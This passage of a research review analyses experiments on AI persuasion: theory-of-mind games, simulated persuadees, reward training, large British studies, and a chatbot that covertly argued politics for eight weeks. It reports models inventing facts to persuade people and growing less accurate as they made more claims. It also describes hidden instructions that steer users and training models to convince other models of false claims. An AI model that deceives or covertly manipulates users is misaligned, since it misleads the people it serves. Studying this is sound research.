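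In the third experiment, 79 participants produced 146 usable games, and the targets acted on their own views. The targets first answered a survey about whether they wanted each attribute to increase or decrease, and in the revealed condition the persuader saw related answers. In that condition, o3 won 17 of 18 games, significantly more often than human persuaders did. In the hidden condition, o3 won 43% of games and human persuaders won 37%, a difference that was far from significant.

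These comparisons exclude any game in which the target's first choice didn't fit their assigned or stated values, which removed half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third. When the researchers included these games, o3 significantly outperformed human persuaders in both conditions of the third experiment, but some of the added targets may already have favoured the persuader's proposal.

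The exclusions also suggest that people chose rather haphazardly. Someone picking at random among three proposals would make the "right" first choice a third of the time, not far below the 39% in the third experiment. If they also made their final choice at random, the persuader would win a third of its games without persuading anyone. The human persuaders' 34% and 37% in the hidden conditions may therefore include little persuasion. The researchers compared success rates with 7.5%, which is the right benchmark only for a target that calculates like the bot. Measuring how much people were persuaded would have required a control group who chose twice without hearing from a persuader. The comparison between o3 and human persuaders doesn't depend on the benchmark.

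### Does persuasion require modelling the target?

Moore and colleagues argue that effective persuasion doesn't require planning theory of mind, because o3 persuaded people despite showing none against the bot. They suggest that o3 relies on associations, such as familiar arguments about a topic or the tendency of more information to persuade, without a causal model of how the target's beliefs and desires produce a choice.

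Results from the team's own 2025 study suggest an alternative to the first step of this argument, that o3 failed because it lacked the ability. The researchers gave o1-preview extra help in the hidden condition, with 20 games for each kind of help. Its success rate rose from about 20% to 60% with an example of a well-played game, and to 80% when it had to choose from a fixed menu of moves that included asking about the target's knowledge and values. The model could evidently use the answers once it had asked the right questions, but it was not in the habit of asking first.

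That isn't conclusive, because knowing that you need to ask is part of planning theory of mind. A hint that the persuader might ask questions didn't help o1-preview much, and the menu may have revealed most of the solution. Weaker models asked more questions with help but didn't win more often. The researchers acknowledge that o3 may have struggled with long plans or with an unusually uncooperative partner, and that the classifier made mistakes. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that revealed a fact.

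o3 also persuaded people without modelling them. It asked them only about 0.4 questions per hidden game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. But people, unlike the bot, volunteer what they think. In one revealed game about ocean energy, a target remarked that ocean health mattered most to them. Whatever its internal process, o3 immediately addressed that concern by arguing that its proposal would build reefs and increase biodiversity.

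The researchers reply that if o3 had won by using what people told it, the same facts should also have persuaded the bot. They calculated that the bot would have sided with o3 after only 2% of the conversations in the hidden condition of the second experiment. This is good evidence that o3 didn't win by choosing the right facts. But the bot responds only to listed facts and never switches in a tie, whereas a person might switch to please the persuader. A tailored argument about why safety matters less than speed would also have no effect on the bot.

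Invented evidence may also have helped o3 persuade its targets, as in the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories. In the printed conversations, o3 claimed in the ocean game that coastal incomes would rise by about 12% in five years, and in a game about school lunches that dietitians had helped to draft its plan. Neither claim comes from the information in the game. A persuader that makes up facts to suit each concern has less need to choose carefully among the true ones.

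The results support the researchers' more modest conclusion that a model's success at persuasion is not evidence that it understands the people it persuades. Whether o3 lacks a causal model of other minds is much harder to determine, and a game against one kind of bot is not enough evidence.

The experiments with people also test tailoring directly, because the revealed condition showed o3 both what the target knew and what they valued. This information raised o3's success rate by 15 points in the second experiment, which wasn't significant, and by 51 points in the third. The 51-point gain comes from 41 games and was no longer significant when the researchers included the games they had excluded. Human persuaders showed no detectable gain in either experiment. Better information about a person may help a model a great deal, but these results are weak evidence for that.

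### Results with newer models

There appear to be no published MindGames results for any model newer than o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The closest experiment is in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could give characters particular beliefs through actions alone. For example, a model could make Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard by letting her see it there, sending her out of the room and then moving it.

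Six models attempted 600 such tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to outperform people. It performed about as well when planning to create false beliefs as when answering questions about them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at the planning than at the questions.

This shows that a newer model can plan around other agents' beliefs. But the characters start with no hidden opinions and only watch, so the model never has to ask them anything. The task is therefore closer to the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 already excelled. GPT-5 is also a 2025 model, so current models may do better at both parts.

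### Clients with a hidden persona

Han, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Ψ-Bench* (Psi-Bench), tested ten models on persuading simulated people, called clients. The 690 test cases are of three kinds: changing a view posted on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, helping someone in psychological distress towards a more positive outlook, and getting someone to agree to an everyday request. DeepSeek-v3.2 played each client from a profile of their personality, background and way of speaking, which the persuader couldn't see. After three rounds, DeepSeek-v3.2 also rated the conversation on nine-point scales for quality, personalization and persuasive effect.

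Most models scored above 7 for quality but much lower for effect. GPT-5.1 had the highest average effect score, at 5.79, and Qwen3-8B the lowest, at 4.05. When Han and colleagues showed the models the client's profile and told them to use it in planning, effect scores rose by an average of 18%.

They also gave two models the least similar profile in their collection, which resembles the false personalization in the donation experiments. The table shows the average effect scores. The "inferred profile" came from a small model they trained to guess the profile from the conversation so far.

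| Persuader | No profile | Wrong profile | Inferred profile | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.74 | 4.26 | 4.80 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4.47 | 4.56 | 5.05 | 5.30 |

On average, only accurate information helped much, but the result varied by task. In debates, the true profile raised DeepSeek's score by 1.06 points and the wrong one by 0.36. About a third of the apparent benefit in debates may therefore have come from planning, or from writing as if to a particular person, rather than from knowing who the person was. For everyday requests, the wrong profile made DeepSeek less persuasive.

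Hackenburg and Margetts found no such gain when they gave GPT-4 real people's profiles. The results may differ partly because a simulated client gets its character from its profile. If the profile describes someone as "results-oriented", the model playing them will probably respond to arguments about results. Real people's profiles don't determine their reactions nearly as directly.

To check their simulations against real people, Han and colleagues had five participants describe themselves and hold 50 conversations with a persuader, then repeated the conversations with simulated versions of the participants. The effect scores correlated at 0.45, so the simulations partly reflected how real conversations would go but were far from interchangeable with people. In a separate check, simulated clients rewrote the last reply in real Reddit debates. The rewritten replies distinguished successful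 from unsuccessful persuasion with a score of 66.9 with a profile and 60.5 without one, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

### What simulated people find persuasive

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models with a trivial persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. The trivial persuader ranked second out of six when an ordinary language model played the persuadee. In one case, repetition moved the simulated person's agreement from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%.

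The researchers then built a persuadee that keeps an explicit record of related beliefs, such as whether short videos harm attention and whether social media make people stupid. Software splits each message into separate arguments and adjusts the probabilities of the relevant beliefs. Against this persuadee, the trivial persuader ranked last, and the order of the other models also changed. A benchmark's ranking of persuaders can therefore depend on how it simulates the people they persuade.

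The same team asked real people how much they agreed after every message from GPT-5. About half of the 84 people in this analysis barely changed their level of agreement, while the rest shifted substantially early on and then moved part of the way back. A simulated person who gives in a little more with every message would not reproduce this pattern.

### Changes in belief as a training reward

Researchers can also use beliefs measured after every message to train a persuader. A reward based only on whether the whole conversation succeeded doesn't show which messages helped. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each change it produced in a simulated persuadee's beliefs.

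The persuadee, played by Qwen3-14B, had a hidden profile that included one of four reasons for resisting: a firm belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of pressure or mixed feelings. After each of its replies, the software made a temporary copy of the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the copy:

- Has the persuader understood what really worries me?
- Is the persuader using effective and suitable strategies?
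- Am I more open to the proposal than before?

The software reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model, then discards the copy, so neither side of the real conversation sees the questions. The belief score B is the average, over the three questions, of the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The reward for turn t is:

reward(t) = [B(t) − B(t−1)] / 2

If a message raises B from −0.2 to 0.4, the persuader receives a reward of 0.3. If the next message annoys the persuadee and B falls to 0.1, the reward is −0.15. The persuader also receives a larger reward or penalty at the end, depending on whether the persuadee accepts, accepts on a condition, puts off the decision or refuses. A judge model also scores the persuader's strategy.

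The training software tracks the persuadee's beliefs and rewards the persuader for changing them. The persuader never has to state an estimate of those beliefs. It may learn to find them out if that helps, but it could also learn arguments that work on most persuadees.

In 120 new scenarios about matters such as health care and personal finance, the trained model won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the same model trained without the belief reward and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the untrained models. The improvement came mainly from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision, and refusals didn't become rarer. The exact gap is uncertain because the researchers ran each training setup only once and reported results for the saved version that did best on these same scenarios.

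The belief reward helped only at a moderate weight. When the researchers doubled its weight, acceptance fell to 30.0%, although the persuadees' beliefs ended up similarly favourable. When it was the only reward, full acceptance fell to 19.2%. The model had learned to make persuadees receptive without getting them to commit. The British petition experiments found a similar split between attitudes and behaviour in real people.

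The trained model also developed a habit that o3 lacked in MindGames, asking about the persuadee's concerns in about 80% of its opening messages. It then asked less and moved on to specific plans and requests for a decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a similar pattern without this training, so asking first may be more common in newer models, or in tasks that resemble giving advice more than solving a puzzle. Liu and colleagues compared the trained model's habits with those of the untrained Qwen3-4B, but not with those of the version trained without the belief reward, so it isn't clear whether the model learned to ask because of that reward.

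The model remained persuasive with persuadees it hadn't trained on, winning full acceptance from 75% of those played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5. But all of these persuadees were language models following the same written rules, which required them to lose patience with repeated arguments. The rules may protect against the mindless agreement that Moore and colleagues found, but they also define good persuasion for the persuadee, and the persuader may have learned to satisfy that definition. Researchers would need to test the model with people to find out whether it learned something about them.

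## Experiments with 77,000 people comparing personal data, prompts and training

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the value of personal data with that of larger models, extra training and better prompts, in three experiments with 19 models and 707 political positions. Hackenburg and colleagues trained persuaders on conversations with real people, whereas Liu and colleagues trained theirs on simulated people a year later.

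Hackenburg and colleagues' total of 76,977 British adults counts people once for each experiment they joined. In the accepted version of the paper, they note that there were 42,357 separate individuals.

Each participant rated their agreement with one position on three scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. A model then argued for the position over two to ten exchanges, and participants answered the same questions again. They could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

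The range of positions matters because Hackenburg and Margetts' result seemed to depend heavily on their choice of four issues.

### Three ways of using personal data

The team gave the models personal data in three ways:

1. **In the prompt.** In the first experiment, the model's instructions for some participants included their starting score and the explanation they had just written.
2. **In fine-tuning,** which is further training on selected examples. In the second experiment, the team trained open models, which anyone can download and modify, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first. About half of these examples came with the person's score, their explanation and nine other facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their view and how important they found the issue.
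3. **In a reward model,** a separate model that scores possible replies. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. In the second and third experiments, the persuader wrote at least 12 drafts at every turn and the reward model picked one. In a random half of conversations, the reward model also had the score, the explanation and the nine facts.

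Suppose someone writes that they tried a month without meat and felt tired. With the first method, the model receives this before its first message and can open with iron and protein. With the third method, the reward model can pick a draft about iron only if the persuader has written one.

On average across all methods and experiments, personal data made conversations 0.43 points more persuasive (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without it moved people 8.5 points, so the data increased the effect by about 5%. The gain was no more than 1 point for any method in any experiment.

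This is firm evidence that personal data can make messages slightly more persuasive. Smaller experiments could hardly have detected such a small effect. The American studies of immigration and education would have needed roughly 12 times as many people to detect a difference of 0.43 points reliably. The estimate lies within the wide intervals from Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment and the Polish one, so the three results are compatible.

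The table compares personal data with the other changes the team tested.

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, all methods | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |

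Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training and prompting matter more than personal data. The reward model clearly added more than personal data only with open models. With commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, it added 0.63 points, not clearly more than the average gain from personal data. The gain from scale is also less certain for commercial models, where ten times the computation was associated with only 0.32 points more persuasion (interval −1.18 to 1.85).

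The developers' own training made a larger difference. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.76 points, compared with 8.62 for an August 2024 version that was probably about the same size. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the two versions.

The reward model also raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems this way. However, the reward model that picked the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the complete system was not small.

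### Does a small gain mean that people are alike?

Hackenburg and colleagues say the small gain from personal data supports theories in which people respond to the same message in similar ways. In the formula for the maximum gain from tailoring, this would mean that the best message is usually the same for different people.

This argument is stronger here than it was for Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, because the reward model was trained on tens of thousands of real outcomes, whereas GPT-4 had to guess what would work on whom. But these systems achieved 0.43 points, and the maximum could be a good deal higher. The reward model could only choose among the drafts it received. Some of the models in the first experiment were also very weak, including one with half a billion parameters, and the newest model in the study dates from March 2025.

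The main objection is that a conversation is still specific to the person when the model isn't given personal data beforehand. The meat eater who felt tired will probably say so in reply to the model's first message, and the model can then talk about iron. Including the same sentence in the prompt saves one exchange. The experiments therefore measured what extra data adds to a conversation that already adapts at every turn, and the total effect of tailoring could be much larger.

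A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and the conversation moved them 3.60 points more. Some of this advantage may come from answering the person, but a conversation also takes longer and has room for more arguments. The American experiments found no clear advantage for conversation, although they were large enough to detect a gap of 3 points.

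The Polish experiment came closer to isolating how much responding to people adds to persuasion, because its restricted model had to ignore voters' concerns and questions, but its estimate was very imprecise. A better test would have a model present its strongest general arguments at the length of a normal conversation, whatever the person typed. If that moved people almost 8.5 points, responding to what they typed would add little.

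### Eight ways to argue

In all three experiments, the model also received one of eight instructions at random:

- Information: present many facts and pieces of evidence.
- Storytelling: share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative.
- Norms: show that other people agree, especially people who are similar to the participant or important to them.
- Moral reframing: connect the position to moral values that the person already holds.
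- Deep canvassing: draw out the person's views and listen to them before giving any arguments.
- Debate: combine rhetorical devices from debates in the British Parliament.
- Mega: read descriptions of all these strategies and use any of them, or none.
- Basic: be as persuasive as possible.

The information prompt moved people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive. The second-best prompt did 1.37 points better than the basic one. Moral reframing and deep canvassing both did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

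Moral reframing and deep canvassing depend more on the individual than the other strategies on the list. For someone who values loyalty, a model using moral reframing might present eating less imported beef as a way to stand by local farmers. If it misjudges the person's values, its reply is wasted on an argument they don't care about. A model using deep canvassing would first ask what the person eats and why. The answers make its later arguments more specific, but asking leaves fewer exchanges for making them. The personalized climate chatbot also had fewer exchanges left for arguments because it used two of its five rounds to collect details.

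Human canvassers have durably changed attitudes through long, personal conversations, so the results don't show that these methods are weak in general. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that they may work poorly for a model, for example because people think AI has less empathy. A nine-minute chat may also be too short for a method that starts with listening.

### Counting the claims

To find out why the information prompt worked, the team had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The average conversation had 5.6 claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

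Across the eight prompts, the correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.76 (interval 0.05 to 0.99), so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more attitude change (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

Even a precise correlation across prompts would be weak evidence that the claims themselves persuade people. The team assigned prompts at random, so we know that the information prompt caused both the additional claims and the additional persuasion. But a prompt changes many things at once. A model told to present evidence may also write more, sound more certain and stay closer to the subject. Deep canvassing leads to fewer claims because the model asks questions, and it might persuade less because people find the questions tiresome. Either effect could produce a correlation between claims and persuasion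 even if the claims were not what persuaded people.

The correlation is also based on only eight prompts. The information prompt consistently produced the most claims and was the most persuasive overall, so it strongly influences the correlation.

The reward model had apparently learned to pick replies that were more persuasive mostly for reasons other than the number of claims. With open models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 points of persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims would explain only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. This calculation assumes that a claim adds the same amount of persuasion in both comparisons, which may be wrong, but the gap between 0.35 and 2.32 points is large.

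Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions, and 75% among commercial models. In the conspiracy experiments, the effect was also much smaller when the model could not use facts. Evidence clearly matters, but it is much less certain that adding claims alone makes a model more persuasive. Researchers could test this by randomly deleting some claims from a model's replies before people see them.

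If the number of claims does matter, making more of them may reduce the need for tailoring. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists several possible reasons why more claims would persuade people, including that each person is more likely to meet the argument that works on them. A model that gives 25 reasons to eat less meat will probably include the one about iron. Its message then resembles the combined text in the invented example at the start of this report, to which a correct guess could add little. Nobody has tested whether personal data helps more when a model can make only a few claims.

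### More claims, less accuracy

A second model with access to web search rated each of the 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. It gave 81% of them more than 50. The information prompt lowered this share in the most persuasive models:

| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
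| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a university news item, says that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. The experiments compared models, prompts and kinds of training rather than individual arguments, so they don't show that a false argument persuades people more than a true one. Some results suggest that it doesn't. Llama 3.1 405B was no more persuasive when told to make up information than when given the ordinary information prompt, and if anything slightly less (−0.73 points, P = 0.157). However, the instruction to make up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

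The errors may be a by-product of asking for so many facts, since a model that runs out of solid evidence can start inventing it. They would still be harmful. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the language model, prompt, training and personal data used in each. These conversations shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and about 30% of the language models' claims in them were inaccurate.

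People seem to be poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Expert humans against a slower model

The same paper, from June 2026, tests the role of volume more directly. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary survey participants and about 14 points for AI models with the information prompt.

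Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. In the next experiment, the researchers also included an AI whose messages had to be roughly as short and as slow as a debater's.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
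|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | Reference |

After coaching, the debaters were about as persuasive as the restricted AI (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), but still much less persuasive than the unrestricted one. It isn't clear how much the coaching helped, because the debaters' improvement of about 1 point could be due to chance (P = 0.20).

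The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the researchers argue that this explains most of its lost advantage. Their evidence is stronger than a correlation across prompts because the model and the strategy stayed the same. But the restriction also changed the length and speed of the replies, which could themselves affect persuasion. People felt they had learned less from the restricted AI, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and felt less understood, by about 7 points. A model with 294 words may have more room to answer what someone has just written, so shortening its replies could also make them less tailored.

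In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This comparison is only suggestive because the persuaders chose their own approach, but it agrees with the weak results for moral reframing and deep canvassing.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

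### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. In ordinary use, people ask chatbots about recipes, spreadsheets and holidays, so a chatbot meant to persuade them has to wait for a chance to raise its subject. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a working chatbot to find out what difference this makes.

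The researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters, mostly from California and Florida, who used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. Participants could import a document describing their preferences from the assistant they already used. The researchers then secretly changed the chatbot's instructions for 1,422 participants. Whenever a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two arguing against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation and only where it seemed natural.

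Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks. The researchers assigned 632 of these people to have one conversation, as part of the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income. About 81% of them answered the survey.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
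| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for or against $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely significant in a one-sided test (P = 0.025). The interval for the last row runs from −1.6 to +3.7 points, where a negative value means an effect in the wrong direction.

In the first five weeks, only a third of the covert group saw the chatbot mention basic income, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even with these changes, the chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

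The rarity of covert arguments can't fully explain why their effect was so small. Among people who received one, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 words in the open chat. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for an argument saw more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but their views didn't change more.

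The comparison is somewhat unfair to the covert chatbot, because people answered the questions immediately after the open conversation but might have read a covert argument weeks before. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of actually receiving an argument was 0.14 standard deviations. The effect of the open conversation would also fade, but Velez and colleagues cancelled the follow-up that would have measured how much. If the open conversation's effect kept 40% of its strength after a month, as GPT-4o's conversations roughly did in the British experiments, it would still be about four times the covert effect.

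The models could persuade people subtly when the subject was certain to come up. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present social media favourably. Their views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and part of the shift remained three weeks later.

### What this implies for misuse

The fear behind the experiment is that a company could quietly change its chatbot's instructions and move millions of users towards a policy or a candidate. The results suggest that such a campaign would have a small effect on most people. They also suggest that to be more persuasive, the chatbot would have to bring up politics more often or argue at greater length, which would make users more likely to notice.

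Some participants noticed even the restrained version. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and was slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. But the group didn't use it measurably less during the eight weeks, so the predicted commercial penalty has not yet been observed.

Even a small effect could do harm, because one percentage point could decide a close election, and the experiment can't rule out an effect of three points. Velez and colleagues also gave their chatbot mild instructions and no special training, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, and views of a well-known candidate would probably be harder to change. Chatbots would also have few openings to influence those views.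 According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

Outside auditors could look for covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political. Tailoring would make this harder. In the experiment, the direction of the argument depended on the user's existing view, so an auditor with a new account might have seen no slant, or a slant in only one direction. Auditors would need test accounts with different histories and opinions.

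The experiment is less informative about misuse by people who don't own a popular chatbot. A campaign can start an open conversation by text message, and its model can then argue at length with anyone who replies. The results from paid conversations are more relevant to people who reply, although these people may differ from those who take surveys. The difficulty is getting a reply. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that attention is harder to obtain than persuasion, and cites an estimate that includes the cost of reaching people. Persuading one voter with a language model would cost $48 to $75, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. A campaign could therefore persuade up to twice as many people for the same money, a real advantage but a much smaller one than the low price of generating text might suggest.

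## What happens when the prompt prescribes a persuasion strategy

A campaign can tell a model how to argue without knowing anything about the voter. In the British experiments with 77,000 people, some prompts that prescribed a strategy were more persuasive than a plain request to persuade, and others were less. The effect of an instruction depends partly on how the model would have argued without it.

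### A persuader's range of actions

At any point in a conversation, a persuader can ask a question, concede a point, cite a fact, tell a story or do something else. Its range of actions is the set of these possible moves and how often it would make each one.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they tried a month without meat and felt tired. A language model generates text partly at random, so 100 replies to the same message will differ. The invented numbers below show how an instruction might change the replies.

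| Instruction | Ask | Concede | Cite a fact | Tell a story | Offer a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be persuasive | 30 | 15 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Lead with facts | 5 | 10 | 80 | 5 | 0 |
| Use no facts | 45 | 25 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 20 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 45 |

An instruction to lead with facts changes how often the model uses each persuasive move. An instruction not to use facts, as in one version of the conspiracy dialogues, rules a move out. The last instruction adds a move that the model would not have made by itself. Each instruction also affects moves it doesn't mention, because a reply has limited room. A model that cites more facts includes fewer questions, so the conversation may never reveal that the real obstacle is, for example, a partner who loves steak.

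Prescribing a strategy helps only if the model would do worse choosing for itself. Suppose half of all people respond only to facts and the other half only to questions, and that the right strategy shifts a person by 2 points while the wrong one has no effect. A model that always cites facts then averages 1 point. A model that picks the right strategy 40% of the time averages 0.8 points, so telling it to always cite facts would make it more persuasive. A model that picks correctly 70% of the time averages 1.4 points, so the same instruction would make it less persuasive.

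A fixed strategy, like a general message, is less persuasive than a tailored one only when the persuader guesses well enough what will work on the listener.

### What changes when someone asks for persuasion

Even a request that names no strategy can change which persuasion techniques a model uses. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) counted persuasion techniques in 6,000 simulated conversations about marketing, mental health, politics and general knowledge. Each conversation began with a question based on a Reddit post. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered, and a model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or venting.

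In one condition, the prompt only asked the model to continue the conversation. In the other, it asked the model to respond persuasively, with the goal of convincing the user that the answer was correct. Another model then labelled up to three techniques in each reply.

The request raised the share of replies using logical appeals by 8.4 percentage points, to 77.4%. It raised framing, or presenting something in a light that favours one conclusion, by 18.4 points, to about 53%. The largest drop the researchers highlight was 17.6 points, to 3.7%, for "reflective thinking", which includes questions that lead people to examine their own reasons.

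A model that stops asking such questions also stops learning about the person. In MindGames, o3 similarly made its pitch before finding out what the target valued. But the limit of three labels per reply may exaggerate the drop, since a reply with more framing and logic has less room for a third label. The persuasive prompt also described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information, which may have encouraged it to explain rather than ask questions. In a validation test, only about 58% of the labels matched those of human annotators.

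When prompts didn't ask for persuasion, all but three of 7,657 replies still contained at least one of 40 listed techniques. The list includes encouragement and step-by-step reasoning, which are hard to avoid when giving advice. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a reply containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive, and they didn't measure anyone's beliefs.

The models varied their persuasion techniques more by subject than by the user's style. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. The mix of techniques was similar across the 15 user styles, although the models used more evidence when responding to factual questions and more compliments when responding to personal anecdotes. These styles describe only how a user talks, and a model might adapt more to the reasons a user gives.

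### PersuaBot and strategies that nobody listed

Developers of earlier persuasive chatbots usually wrote a list of strategies in advance. Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, let the language model come up with them instead. Their system, PersuaBot, worked in five steps:

1. A language model, such as GPT-3.5, wrote a reply without any prescribed strategy.
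2. The system divided the reply into parts and named the strategy behind each.
3. It checked the claims in each part against a collection of documents, such as a charity's website.
4. If the documents didn't support a claim, it searched them for facts that could serve the same strategy.
5. It wrote a new reply from the strategies and the supported facts.

In one example, the model tried to win a donation to Save the Children with a story about Maria, a fictional girl whom the charity had supposedly helped return to school. PersuaBot kept the strategy of telling a child's story, but told the story of Maha and Maya, two sisters whom the charity had helped after a landmine injured them in Yemen.

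The researchers counted 72 different strategies in simulated donation conversations alone. They then asked 160 people to each talk with one of four chatbots about donating and rate how persuasive it was.

| Chatbot | Persuasiveness (1 to 5) | Claims that the documents supported |
|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 3.9 | 94.3% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 3.5 | 76.1% |
| Chatbot with preset strategies | 3.3 | 79.9% |
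| Chatbot built for factual accuracy | 3.1 | 88.8% |

PersuaBot did better than the chatbot with preset strategies, but it also had better facts. GPT-3.5 alone, which had neither preset strategies nor fact-checking, scored 0.2 points higher than the preset chatbot, but with 40 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. PersuaBot's lead over GPT-3.5 alone isn't statistically clear either.

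Furumai and colleagues showed that a model's own strategies can replace a handwritten list without an obvious loss, which saves developers work when they move to a new subject. They didn't show that choosing its own strategies makes a model more persuasive. The conversations were role-plays, and the researchers measured ratings rather than donations.

### Training a model to choose

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training could improve a model's choice of persuasion strategy. One language model had to convince another of something false, for example that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris instead of Munich.

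The researchers first gave the persuaders 11 fixed strategies, with the same model playing both persuader and listener. Success rates varied widely by strategy. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 29.0% of the time with no strategy prompt, 41.6% when told to present its information as rare or exclusive, and 13.2% when told to discourage the listener from trusting other sources. All four models did better with "fluency", which meant clear, rhythmic and memorable language, than with no strategy.

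For most models, the best strategy varied with whether the false claim was about a person, a place, culture or everyday life, so Ju and colleagues conclude that no strategy fits every case. But by a rough calculation from their results, using the best strategy for each subject would raise a model's overall success rate by less than 1 percentage point over its best single strategy. It would add nothing for GPT-4o, because fluency was best for all four subjects. Choosing a strategy for each individual claim might add more.

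For the training, three smaller models wrote messages with different strategies about up to 3,000 false claims. The researchers paired messages that had worked with ones that had failed, then used direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair.

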